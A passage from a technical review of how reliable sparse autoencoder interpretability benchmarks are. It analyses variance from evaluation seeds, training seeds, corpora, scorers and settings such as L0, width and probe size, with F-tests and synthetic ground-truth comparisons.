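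A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent may really behave differently in different kinds of text. One latent's descriptions were about bacteria and diseases on three corpora, but about computer viruses on GitHub code. The corpus also affects which latents can be scored. Of the latents sampled for Pythia-160M, 258 fired on the Pile sample but only 215 on Wikipedia.

Small samples explain much of the noise in the scores of single latents. With ten activating and ten random passages and a yes-or-no answer for each, one different answer changes the detection score by 0.05. An SAE's average score is much steadier, and can be repeatable even when the scores of its individual latents are not. Across the five draws on Pythia-160M, the average detection score had a standard deviation of about 0.007 with roughly 240 latents. Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 for 1,000 latents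 would correspond to about 0.008 at that sample size. The two studies therefore agree where they overlap, even though one reports a CV below 1% and the other an ICC near zero.

### Explainers, scorers and prompts

The small effect of the explainer may be due to the similar size and capability of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini. Even so, the average simulation score on Apertus-8B rose from 0.672 with Gemini Flash to 0.709 with GPT-4o mini. According to van der Ben and colleagues' review of earlier work, larger explainers write better descriptions and get higher scores, while using a smaller scorer lowers detection and fuzzing scores. Showing the explainer more examples raises scores slightly. If the examples include only the strongest activations, the descriptions become specific but miss weaker activations.

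Van der Ben and colleagues tested one prompt change, limiting descriptions to ten words. This lowered simulation scores on Apertus-8B and made little difference on Pythia-160M. They used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so their percentages leave out any effect of changing the scorer. Gemini Flash also wrote the paraphrases, which could make scores look less sensitive to wording than they are. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases instead, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, but the ICCs for detection and fuzzing rose slightly.

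Their estimate of the architecture effect includes training-seed noise, because they scored only one SAE per architecture and model. On Apertus-8B, the SAEs also differed in training length, width and, above all, sparsity. BatchTopK kept 160 latents active on an average token, while the reported sparsity of the ReLU SAE implies about 4,000. They call all the architecture gaps on Apertus-8B small, but BatchTopK averaged 0.700 in detection and Matryoshka 0.619. That gap is roughly 0.7 standard deviations of the latents' scores, which is closer to large than to small on their own scale.

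### Why a fixed choice is harmless in one paper and not across papers

A choice such as the corpus or the judging model shifts scores in a systematic way. If paper $p$ uses the same pipeline for every SAE, its score for architecture $a$ is roughly

$$\text{score}_{a,p} = q_a + b_p + \text{noise} ,$$

where $q_a$ is the architecture's average score under a reference pipeline and $b_p$ is the shift caused by the paper's choices. Within the paper, $b_p$ is the same for all candidates and drops out of every difference. The scores may all be too high or too low, but the gaps between them are unaffected. Between papers $p$ and $r$, the difference also contains $b_p - b_r$, which has nothing to do with the architectures. Rescoring can't average it out, because it is the same in every run.

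The simulation scores for Pythia-160M show how large this shift can be. On the Pile, the ReLU SAE scored 0.756 and the BatchTopK SAE 0.682. In the corpus experiment, moving from the Pile to GitHub code lowered the BatchTopK average by 0.138. Suppose code lowers ReLU's score by the same amount, and one paper scores ReLU on code while another scores BatchTopK on the Pile. ReLU would score 0.618, and a reader comparing the two papers would conclude that BatchTopK is better by 0.064.

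The shift cancels within a paper only if it affects all candidates equally. If one architecture has more code-specific latents than the others, evaluating on code will change its score by a different amount, so the gap between them will depend on the corpus. Metric settings such as $k$ or $N$ can have the same effect, and some can reverse a ranking.

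## How much a score changes when the dictionary is trained again

Measuring how much a score depends on the training seed requires training each design several times and scoring every run the same way. Chanin did this for four closely related designs. The 12 training runs took about 36 hours on one GPU, and scoring the snapshots of these SAEs and four others took another 500 to 650 hours.

### Four variants, three seeds and nine snapshots

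All 12 dictionaries are Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents and a $k$ of 100, trained on 300 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most Matryoshka SAEs use the same nested prefixes throughout training. Chanin instead drew $n$ random prefix lengths between 64 and 32,768 latents at every training step, and always added the full dictionary as another prefix. The four variants differ only in $n$, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4. A larger $n$ covers the range of lengths more evenly at each step but makes training slower. Developers often face small design choices like this one and would like to use a benchmark to make them.

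Chanin trained each variant with three seeds, saved a snapshot every 30 million tokens, and excluded snapshots from before 60 million tokens as a warm-up. That leaves nine snapshots per run and 108 scores for each of 34 metrics. The main text gives ten snapshots, but the analysis in the appendix uses nine. Many of the 34 are the same metric at different values of $k$ or $N$.

Let $x_{v,s,t}$ be the score of variant $v$ with seed $s$ at snapshot $t$. The analysis splits the variance into three components:

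$$V_{\text{variant}} = \operatorname{Var}_v\big(\operatorname{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{v,s,t}\big), \qquad V_{\text{seed}} = \operatorname{mean}_v \operatorname{Var}_s\big(\operatorname{mean}_t\, x_{v,s,t}\big), \qquad V_{\text{snap}} = \operatorname{mean}_{v,s} \operatorname{Var}_t\big(x_{v,s,t}\big).$$

$V_{\text{variant}}$ measures how far apart the variants' averages are, $V_{\text{seed}}$ measures how much runs of the same variant differ, and $V_{\text{snap}}$ measures how much the score changes within a run. Each component's variance share is that component divided by the sum of all three. $V_{\text{snap}}$ also includes steady improvement during training, so a metric that rises a lot between the first and last snapshots has a smaller variant share, even if its scores otherwise fluctuate little.

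For each seed, Chanin also averaged the scores over the snapshots and recorded which variant came first. He then compared the full order of the variants between seeds using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two seeds give the same order and −1 if they give reversed orders. The table shows some of the results. KL divergence measures how much the language model's next-token probabilities change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

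| Metric | Variant share | Seed share | Snapshot share | Different winners on three seeds | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents alive | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 1 | 1.00 |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.67 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.20 |
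| Autointerp | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 2 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.87 |
| SCR, $N=2$ | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 2 | −0.20 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 3 | −0.20 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 3 | −0.20 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 3 | −0.33 |

Squared error ranks the variants in the same order on every seed, with $n=1$ best, followed by 2, 3 and 4. If the variants were equally good, three seeds would produce the same order with probability 1/576. The order probably comes from the loss, since each extra prefix adds a term for a smaller dictionary and leaves less weight for the full one.

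Seven metrics have a variant share above 0.20, which Chanin treats as reliable evidence of a difference between variants. They are squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, the share of latents alive, sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$, and RAVEL disentangle. Explained variance is only a rescaled squared error on the same data, so these metrics provide fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence. The best variant also depends on the metric. On every seed, $n=1$ ranks first on squared error and $n=2$ ranks first on sae-probes at $k=5$.

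Nine metrics have a different winner on each seed, among them SCR and TPP at their usual setting of $N=10$. Someone who trained each variant once and compared these scores would get a winner that depends on the seed. But this is also what equally good variants would often produce. With four variants and random winners, the chance of three different ones is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{4} = 0.375 .$$

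By chance, about 13 of the 34 metrics (38%) would have three different winners and about two would have the same winner every time. In the panel, nine metrics have three different winners and nine have the same winner every time. The nine consistent metrics are more surprising, but overlapping metrics tend to agree, so the count exaggerates the evidence. Chanin also gives the 38% figure and treats the changing winners as an illustration rather than as independent evidence.

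When rankings are random, the mean rank correlation over three pairs of seeds falls below zero about 55% of the time, so the negative correlations here don't mean that seeds systematically reverse each other's rankings.

### A null model without training seeds

The threshold of 0.20 comes from a simulation. Chanin generated 5,000 panels in which all 108 scores were independent random numbers, and the variant share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand. In such data, two snapshots of one run are no more alike than snapshots of two different runs. Averaging over nine snapshots then removes most of the noise, and the expected components are in the ratio

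$$V_{\text{variant}} : V_{\text{seed}} : V_{\text{snap}} = \tfrac{1}{27} : \tfrac{1}{9} : 1 ,$$

which makes the variant share about 0.03 and the seed share about 0.10. Many of the real metrics look nothing like this. SCR at $N=2$, for example, has a seed share of 0.70, so its snapshots clearly aren't independent.

Suppose instead that the variants are equally good, that scores don't change between snapshots, and that each run has its own seed effect with variance $\tau^2$. Runs of the same variant then differ with variance $\tau^2$. Each variant's average over three runs still contains a third of that variance, so the expected variant share is about

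$$\frac{\tau^2/3}{\tau^2/3 + \tau^2} = 0.25 .$$

If seed noise were the only source of variation, a metric would exceed the 0.20 threshold about 55% of the time, so a share above 0.20 is weak evidence unless the seed share is small. Chanin reports that the set of metrics above the threshold changes little under bootstrapping (repeating the analysis on resampled data), but bootstrapping does not correct a null model that leaves out the seed.

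A fairer test treats each training run as one observation. Averaging every run over its snapshots leaves 12 numbers, three for each variant. A one-way analysis of variance, the standard test for differences between several group averages, compares the spread between variants with the spread between seeds:

$$F = \frac{3\,V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{seed}}} = 3 \times \frac{\text{variant share}}{\text{seed share}} .$$

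The factor of 3 is the number of seeds per variant. The test has $4-1=3$ degrees of freedom for the variants and $4 \times (3-1) = 8$ for the seeds. If the variants are equally good and the seed effects are roughly normal, $F$ exceeds 4.07 5% of the time.

The $F$ values below were calculated from the paper's published shares and are not the paper's own results. The shares have only two decimals, so the $F$ values with a small seed share are imprecise. The formula assumes that the variances were computed by dividing by the number of values minus one. The paper's simulated probabilities are consistent with this assumption. If it is wrong, each $F$ would be a ninth smaller.

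| Metric | Calculation | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, $N=500$ | $3 \times 0.05 / 0.01$ | about 15 (9 to 33 with rounding) |
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | $3 \times 0.27 / 0.08$ | 10.1 |
| KL divergence | $3 \times 0.12 / 0.04$ | 9.0 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | $3 \times 0.25 / 0.09$ | 8.3 |
| TPP, $N=2$ | $3 \times 0.17 / 0.08$ | 6.4 |
| Autointerp | $3 \times 0.16 / 0.11$ | 4.4 (4.0 to 4.7 with rounding) |
| RAVEL disentangle | $3 \times 0.25 / 0.26$ | 2.9 |
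| sae-probes, $k=2$ | $3 \times 0.15 / 0.34$ | 1.3 |
| SCR, $N=2$ | $3 \times 0.11 / 0.70$ | 0.5 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | $3 \times 0.05 / 0.71$ | 0.2 |

The seed share rounds to zero for squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the share of latents alive, so $F$ is above 200 for each. Including the first five rows of the table, nine metrics have an $F$ clearly above 4.07. Autointerp and the language model's next-token loss (about 4.0) are too close to 4.07 to classify.

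The main change from the original list is that RAVEL disentangle drops out. Runs of the same variant differ so much on this metric that seed noise could easily produce a variant share as large as the 0.25 observed. Its rank correlation of 0.20 also suggests this. KL divergence and TPP at $N=2$ and $N=500$ are added. Their variant shares are small because most of their variance arises within runs, but the part common to all runs cancels when runs are compared at the same snapshots.

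A metric can be consistent across seeds without measuring quality. For TPP at $N=500$, the same variant wins on every seed, but scores fall as training continues, so the winner is the variant whose score fell least.

With 34 metrics tested, about 1.7 would also be expected to exceed 4.07 by chance even if none depended on $n$. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, raises the critical value to about 14. The four measures with $F$ above 200 are well above this, sae-probes is below it at every $k$, and TPP at $N=500$ is uncertain because of rounding. The correction is strict when metrics overlap as much as these do. But the pattern within sae-probes is another reason for caution, because it is hard to see why the variants would differ at $k=1$ and $k=5$ but not at $k=2$, where $F$ is only 1.3 and the rank correlation is −0.07.

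Variants may still differ in quality when $F$ is small. With three runs each, the difference between two variants' averages has to be at least about 1.9 times the standard deviation between seeds to be significant at the 5% level, so the test can miss smaller real differences.

### What the seed share contains

Part of the seed share comes from variation within runs, because averaging nine snapshots reduces snapshot noise without removing it. If the snapshots were independent, $V_{\text{seed}}$ would include a ninth of $V_{\text{snap}}$. For sae-probes at $k=1$ that would be $0.65/9 = 0.07$, nearly all of the seed share of 0.08. For sparse probing at $k=1$ it would be $0.24/9 = 0.03$, out of a seed share of 0.71. The estimate is rough, because a trend common to all runs adds to $V_{\text{snap}}$ but not to $V_{\text{seed}}$, and neighbouring snapshots of a run are probably similar. Still,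 it suggests that the two probing metrics differ greatly in how much they depend on the training run.

The seed share may also include evaluation noise. Chanin mostly left the metrics at their SAEBench defaults, which include a fixed evaluation seed, so the probing examples were probably the same for every snapshot. A run whose latents happened to suit those examples would then score well at all nine snapshots, and its high scores would look like an effect of training. Scoring each run with several evaluation seeds would separate evaluation noise from the effect of training.

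The random prefix lengths in these SAEs presumably change with the seed, which adds another source of chance. Ordinary Matryoshka SAEs have fixed prefixes and lack this variation, so the size of their seed effect could be different. The panel also covers only one layer of one language model.

A comparison of two finished SAEs is also noisier than a comparison of these averages, because a published score normally comes from the final checkpoint alone and so contains the full snapshot noise, which the averages spread over nine snapshots. The averages also include snapshots from as early as 60 million tokens, a fifth of the way through training, so a variant that learns quickly may have a high average without being the best at the end.

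The components are published as shares, and the spread between seeds in score units appears only as shaded bands on graphs. The panel therefore doesn't provide a minimum reliable difference for training seeds, comparable to the one for evaluation seeds.

### Scores over several seeds in other work

An early example is *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, which compares ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the language model's output probabilities instead of reconstructing the activation. Dan Braun and his co-authors trained each design with two seeds for a sample of sparsity settings in three layers of GPT-2. They plotted L0 and the increase in next-token loss for both seeds, and judged the training runs robust to the seed. The gap between designs is large, with end-to-end SAEs increasing the loss less than 45% as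 much as ordinary ones at the same L0.

Two seeds may be enough to show that a gap of this size isn't due to chance, but they give a very imprecise estimate of the noise. For a single setting, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about 32 times it. Pooling settings narrows the interval because each one adds a degree of freedom. With the eight settings in the Matryoshka panel, it runs from 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate.

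In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung used three seeds for one reconstruction comparison, which combined their method with a gradually changing sparsity penalty on Pythia-160M. Other researchers, such as Paulo and Belrose, trained dictionaries with several seeds mainly to compare latents, not to measure the spread of benchmark scores.

Error bars on a benchmark chart may show variation across datasets rather than training seeds. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals for its SAEBench results, calculated from the spread across datasets. Such intervals show how much a score depends on the choice of datasets. They can be too wide for comparing two SAEs on the same datasets, since a hard dataset lowers both scores. They also leave out training-seed noise, because a lucky run may score slightly higher on every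 dataset without changing the spread much.

### Equal scores from different latents

Latents affect explained variance only through their weighted sum on each token, so two runs that represent the same plane with different pairs of directions can produce identical reconstructions. *PhysSAE* states more generally that infinitely many dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity.

Two SAEs can have the same explained variance but different reconstructions, because explained variance is an average over tokens and errors of the same total size can fall in different places. Suppose two concepts are equally rare and equally strong, and a dictionary has room for only one of them. If one run learns a latent for the first concept and another run learns a latent for the second, both lose the same amount of variance and get the same score. A researcher looking for the first concept would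 find it in only one of the dictionaries.

Latents that change from run to run also contribute little to the average. The rates that Gerasimov and colleagues measured on GPT-2 imply that, of the 64 latents active on an average token, about 3 are unstable and about 37 are stable. Replacing every unstable latent would therefore leave most of each reconstruction intact.

Li tested directly whether the recurring latents matter more in image models. For each SAE, Li took the sampled latents that had the same effect as their partners in all four other runs, and compared them with 200 random sets of the same number of sampled latents. On nine SAEs, the recurring latents reconstructed more of the layer's variance than every random set, but on two others they outperformed only 50 and 28 of the 200 sets.

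Some statistics are stable because they average over so many latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* measured the average absolute cosine between pairs of directions within one dictionary, which for 16,384 latents covers about 134 million pairs. The paper reports a standard deviation across three seeds of at most 0.0002, even though its unpenalised SAEs shared under 2% of their latents. Training choices still affect the statistic, and a weight penalty lowered it from 0.043 to 0.036 at a $k$ of 40. But any set of this many random directions in the same 512 dimensions would average about 0.035, so two dictionaries with nothing in common can have nearly the same value.

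The end-to-end SAEs show the same contrast in real training runs. Braun and his co-authors found that loss and sparsity were robust to the seed, but SAEs trained with different seeds learned quite different latents. They suggest that many sets of latents can produce the same output probabilities by different routes through the later layers. When they also required the SAE to reproduce the activations in those layers, the latents were much more similar across seeds.

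A stable score across training runs is not evidence that the runs learned the same latents. But if scores differ by more than evaluation noise, the SAEs differ, because two SAEs with the same latents, encoders and biases could differ in score only by that noise.

Metrics that use only a few latents at a time should be the most sensitive to which latents a run has learned, and the Matryoshka panel partly supports this. For sparse probing at $k=1$, the standard deviation between seeds is about 3.8 times that between variants, and for SCR at $N=2$ it is about 2.5 times. For squared error, which uses every active latent, it is at most about 0.1 times. But sae-probes at $k=1$ also uses a single latent for each task, and its ratio is only about 0.5. Its 113 tasks probably reduce the variation between seeds, because a run that lacks a good latent for one concept may have a better one for another.

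## Settings of the dictionary and of the metric that reorder rankings

Sometimes a single setting decides which of two SAEs looks better. Chanin scored two public Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000. The SCR metric removes the $N$ latents most associated with an unwanted concept. These are the average scores over five evaluation seeds:

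| Latents removed ($N$) | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k SAE | 0.287 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| 65k SAE | 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |

The narrower SAE leads by 0.113 at $N=10$, and the wider one leads by 0.049 at $N=500$. The first gap is about 21 times its standard error and the second about 2.5 times, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain either.

More runs would make both results more precise, but they would not make them agree. Let $h$ stand for the settings. The expected gap between SAEs $A$ and $B$ is

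$$\mathbb{E}[s_A - s_B \mid h] = \Delta_0 + \delta(h) ,$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the gap at some reference settings and $\delta(h)$ is how much more the change of settings raises $A$'s score than $B$'s. Averaging over seeds removes the scatter around this expected gap but leaves $\delta(h)$ unchanged. If it is larger than $\Delta_0$ and has the opposite sign, the ranking reverses.

Changing an SAE setting, such as L0, width, learning rate or the number of training tokens, produces a different dictionary, while changing a metric setting, such as $N$, only affects how a finished dictionary scores.

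### L0, width and training length

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven architectures at six target values of L0 and three widths. The seven were the five described earlier plus Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and P-annealing SAEs, whose sparsity penalty gradually changes from L1 towards a count of active latents.

For the widest dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the ranking by loss recovered is clear when L0 is below 100. BatchTopK is best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. When L0 is between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappear, and only P-annealing and ReLU stay clearly behind.

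The order changes more on other metrics. ReLU SAEs did worse than every other architecture on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but the widest ones had the best sparse probing scores at $k=1$ when their L0 was above 200. Matryoshka's lead on most metrics also depends on L0.

L0 affects the metrics in different directions. Loss recovered tends to rise with L0, as do RAVEL and TPP, which favour values above 400. Autointerp tends to be better at a low L0, while SCR and sparse probing often peak at intermediate values. Comparing the TPP of an SAE with an L0 of 50 to that of one with an L0 of 400 would therefore mostly measure the difference in sparsity.

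Dictionary width changes the size of the gaps between architectures. As width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and autointerp generally improved for all architectures. SCR fell for most but generally rose for Matryoshka, and absorption worsened much less for Matryoshka than for the others. Karvonen and colleagues write in their release notes that Matryoshka's advantage may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries, so a study limited to about 4,000 latents could miss it. The language model also matters, since Matryoshka showed no SCR advantage on Pythia-160M.

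Removing 20 latents takes out a smaller share of a wider dictionary, which could explain why SCR falls with width. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by removing between 5 and 500 latents, and report that wider dictionaries without nesting still did worse. (The figure's caption, however, lists ReLU along with Matryoshka as improving.) They suspect that wide dictionaries split one concept among several narrower latents. Alternatively, the wide dictionaries may have needed more than the 500 million tokens used to train every width.

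There is less evidence on training length. Karvonen and colleagues scored checkpoints of only two architectures, TopK and ReLU, and found that many metrics reached most of their final value within 50 million tokens. In an earlier analysis, they found that TopK needed fewer tokens than ReLU to reach a good autointerp score, so a short training run would favour TopK. Absorption gets worse with longer training, so it is unfair to compare SAEs trained for 500 million tokens with Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained for much longer.

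### Comparing at equal L0 or along the whole curve

The simplest way to keep L0 from distorting a comparison is to match it, but for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs this usually means trying several values of the penalty weight $\lambda$. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) automates the search with a controller that tracks a running average of L0 during training, raising $\lambda$ when the average is above the target and lowering it when the average is below. Each step changes $\lambda$ by at most 0.03%, and by far less when L0 is already moving towards the target.

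Even a modest mismatch can matter. Suppose a score rises by 0.02 whenever L0 doubles. Two equally good SAEs with an L0 of 60 and 80 would then differ by

$$0.02 \times \log_2(80/60) \approx 0.008 ,$$

which is as large as the minimum reliable difference for sae-probes at $k=5$.

A comparison at one L0 ranks designs only at that L0, and two designs may do best at different values. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training each design at several values between 20 and 200 and comparing the curves of score against L0. The ranking is the same across that range if one curve is higher throughout. If the curves cross, the better design depends on the L0 a user needs, and an average over the range would hide this.

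Comparing architectures by their average scores also requires SAEs at the same L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues averaged scores over L0 values from 40 to 200 to show the effect of width, but they warn against comparing architectures with those averages because different architectures' SAEs are distributed differently over that range.

### A tuned method against an untuned baseline

Researchers who propose a new architecture usually tune its settings. If they train the older architecture with settings from an earlier paper, the gap between the two includes the benefit of the extra tuning. Repeating both runs with new seeds would estimate that gap more precisely, but it would still include that benefit.

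A baseline's training recipe can affect its ranking, as it seems to have done in SAEBench. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than newer designs. They then adopted a better training recipe for ReLU, and in the next release ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They believe the earlier result came from the many dead latents in their first ReLU SAEs. But the newer version of the metric also counts partial absorption, so the recipe may not account for the whole reversal. Better training also doesn't necessarily improve a baseline's score on every metric, as this case shows.

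Tuning also inflates the reported score when researchers choose the setting that scored highest. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their scores differ only through noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest score will on average be about 0.015 above the true mean, while a baseline run once has no such upward bias. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias, but the tuned method keeps any real benefit from tuning, so the comparison is still uneven unless the baseline gets a similar search.

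Using the same settings for every architecture doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Karvonen and colleagues trained all seven architectures with a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$. This rules out differences in tuning effort, but if the best learning rate differs between architectures, the shared value favours some of them. Their sweeps don't vary the learning rate, so they can't show how much it affects the ranking.

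Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made more adjustments for individual designs. They tuned several JumpReLU settings for their synthetic data and gave Matryoshka SAEs a new auxiliary loss, which revives the dead latents in each nested dictionary separately. This loss improved Matryoshka's results over the standard auxiliary loss, especially at low L0. Part of Matryoshka's score in their comparison therefore comes from a training detail that earlier Matryoshka SAEs lacked.

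### How many latents to probe

At $k=1$, sparse probing favors an SAE that has a single good latent for, say, French text. An SAE that splits French into separate latents for news, law and conversation would do poorly at $k=1$ but could do well at $k=10$. The two settings can therefore rank SAEs differently without either being wrong.

Chanin found such a disagreement among the four Matryoshka variants described earlier, whose rankings at $k=1$ and $k=10$ had a correlation of −0.4. This is weak evidence of a real reversal because it comes from only four SAEs trained with one seed. Two unrelated rankings of four SAEs would have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 37.5% of the time (9 of the 24 possible orders).

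Metrics agreed more on how to rank SAEs that differed more. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at $k=50$ and $k=100$, and different metrics' rankings of these four SAEs had an average correlation of 0.44. For the four Matryoshka variants, the average was 0.08. When SAEs are nearly equal in quality, both noise and small effects of the settings can change their order.

### A synthetic model with known features

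If two settings of a metric give opposite rankings, the scores alone can't show which ranking is better. Synthetic data can help because the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a synthetic model for this purpose, and Chanin later used it to test the SAEBench metrics.

The model has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature $i$ has a random direction $d_i$ of length 1, and each synthetic activation is

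$$x = b + \sum_i c_i d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant and $c_i$ is zero unless feature $i$ fires. About 34 features fire at a time on average, and some are far more common than others. To imitate concepts such as animals and dogs, 10,880 of the features form 128 trees. A feature below the root can fire only if its parent does, and two children of the same parent never fire together. Weak random correlations link the firing of other features.

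The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because real SAEs are probably also too narrow to represent every feature of a language model. GT-MCC, the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched true features, covers only 4,096 pairs, so it doesn't penalise an SAE for the features it has no room for. A second measure, GT-F1, tests whether each latent fires at the same time as its matched true feature. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

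Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five architectures at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. For most architectures, the spread between seeds was too small to see on the graphs. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 despite poor reconstruction, a pattern similar to the SAEBench results. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but learned the true features poorly. Matryoshka's GT-F1 peaked at about 0.88, below the 0.97 average for simple classifiers trained directly on the activations.

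The resemblance to SAEBench is encouraging, but the synthetic model includes the kind of hierarchy Matryoshka SAEs were designed to handle. It also assumes that every feature is a single direction, and nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how strongly they are correlated. The synthetic features don't share planes like those Gerasimov and colleagues used to make seeds disagree, so the small spread between seeds may not hold for language models.

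Even when the true features are known, rankings depend on the metric and the synthetic data. As L0 rises, GT-MCC rises slightly or levels off, while GT-F1 falls for four of the five architectures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more, SAEs with an L1 penalty had the best GT-MCC, though they had done poorly before.

### Checking the metrics against the true features

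Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this model, one for each combination of five architectures and seven L0 values. Chanin also built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR, but not of autointerp and RAVEL, which need real language. In the SCR version, two unrelated features replace profession and gender.

The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the two measures of true quality:

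| Metric | Settings | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | $N$ = 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 | +0.41 / −0.34 / −0.42 |
| TPP | $N$ = 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 | −0.69 / −0.57 / −0.49 |
| Sparse probing, single features | $k$ = 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 | +0.31 / +0.46 / −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | $k$ = 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.48 / +0.68 / +0.87 | +0.47 / +0.37 / +0.51 |

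At $N=10$, SAEs with a higher SCR score tend to match the true features better, but at $N=500$ they tend to match them worse. Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either measure of quality. TPP meets that standard at $N=500$, though it correlates negatively with GT-F1 at every setting shown. Sparse probing correlates positively with GT-MCC throughout, but at $k=16$ nearly all SAEs score above 0.99 on single features, so the metric barely separates them.

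The reversal for SCR is too large to be due to a few unusual SAEs by chance, but it has at least two possible causes. One is that SCR at $N=500$ removes 500 of 4,096 latents, about an eighth of the dictionary. If a good SAE represents the unwanted feature with one latent, the other 499 removals can only do harm. An eighth of a dictionary with 65,000 latents would be about 8,000, so the synthetic result doesn't show that SCR at $N=500$ is misleading for SAEs of that size.

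The other possible cause is L0. The 35 SAEs differ in both architecture and L0, and GT-MCC changes with L0. A metric that responds only to L0 could therefore correlate strongly with GT-MCC, positively or negatively, without distinguishing between architectures. Computing the correlation separately at each L0 would avoid this, but each correlation would then come from only five SAEs.

Chanin built a perfect SAE from the first 4,096 true features. Even at $N=10$, its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The choice between GT-MCC and GT-F1 can't explain this, because the perfect SAE scores 1.0 on both.

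The training of the classifiers also matters. Chanin repeated the SCR test at $N=10$ with different batch sizes, this time including the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones:

| Batch size | 8 | 16 (default) | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with GT-MCC | +0.72 | +0.79 | +0.70 | +0.54 |

A larger batch means fewer updates over the same number of passes through the data, so the classifier may be less fully trained at a batch size of 64. All four values come from one random set of tasks, and the differences among the first three could easily be noise. Chanin says the classifier's penalty also strongly affects the score, but left out a sweep of penalty values because the results did not change the main findings.

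To test whether the results depend on the synthetic data, Chanin changed how often features fire and how much their strength varies. SCR's correlation with GT-MCC at $N=10$ was 0.90 when strengths varied more, 0.30 when features fired half as often and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin argues that noise in the tasks can't explain such large differences. But each value comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. With five SAEs, even if the true correlation were 0.6, 95% of such tests would give values between about −0.6 and 0.97. The differences are therefore a reason to distrust any single estimate, but weak evidence that SCR works on one kind of data and fails on another.

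### Scores that fall as training continues

Chanin trained the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs mentioned above on 1.5 billion tokens and fitted a straight line to each metric's scores after the first 100 million tokens. TPP rose for all four SAEs when $N$ was 10 or less and fell for all four when $N$ was 50 or more. At $N=10$, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for BatchTopK with $k=50$ and by 0.033 with $k=100$, but rose by 0.005 for Matryoshka with $k=50$.

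Because these trends differ, training length can change a ranking. Over the 1.4 billion tokens covered by the fit, Matryoshka gained about 0.10 relative to BatchTopK at a $k$ of 50, roughly three times the smallest difference that is reliable given evaluation noise. Each SAE was trained with only one seed, so repeating the training with another seed could change the exact figure.

Karvonen and colleagues had reported that scores generally improve during training, in runs that started from untrained SAEs and ended at 500 million tokens. The two findings are compatible, because a score could rise quickly at first and then fall slowly.

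Chanin considers the falling scores a defect of the metrics, on the assumption that longer training makes an SAE better. But longer training also worsens absorption, so a falling score might be correct for a metric of concept separation. That explanation accounts less easily for TPP, which the same training raises at a small $N$ and lowers at a large one. Chanin also writes that the decline at $N=500$ implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the fitted lines leave out the untrained SAEs, and at $N=10$ an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both SCR and TPP.

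### The precedent of disentangled representations

Researchers in disentangled representation learning had met similar problems several years earlier. They try to train a network, without labels, so that each unit encodes one property of an image, such as an object's colour or position. By 2018 there were several competing methods, and new papers usually reported better scores than older ones.

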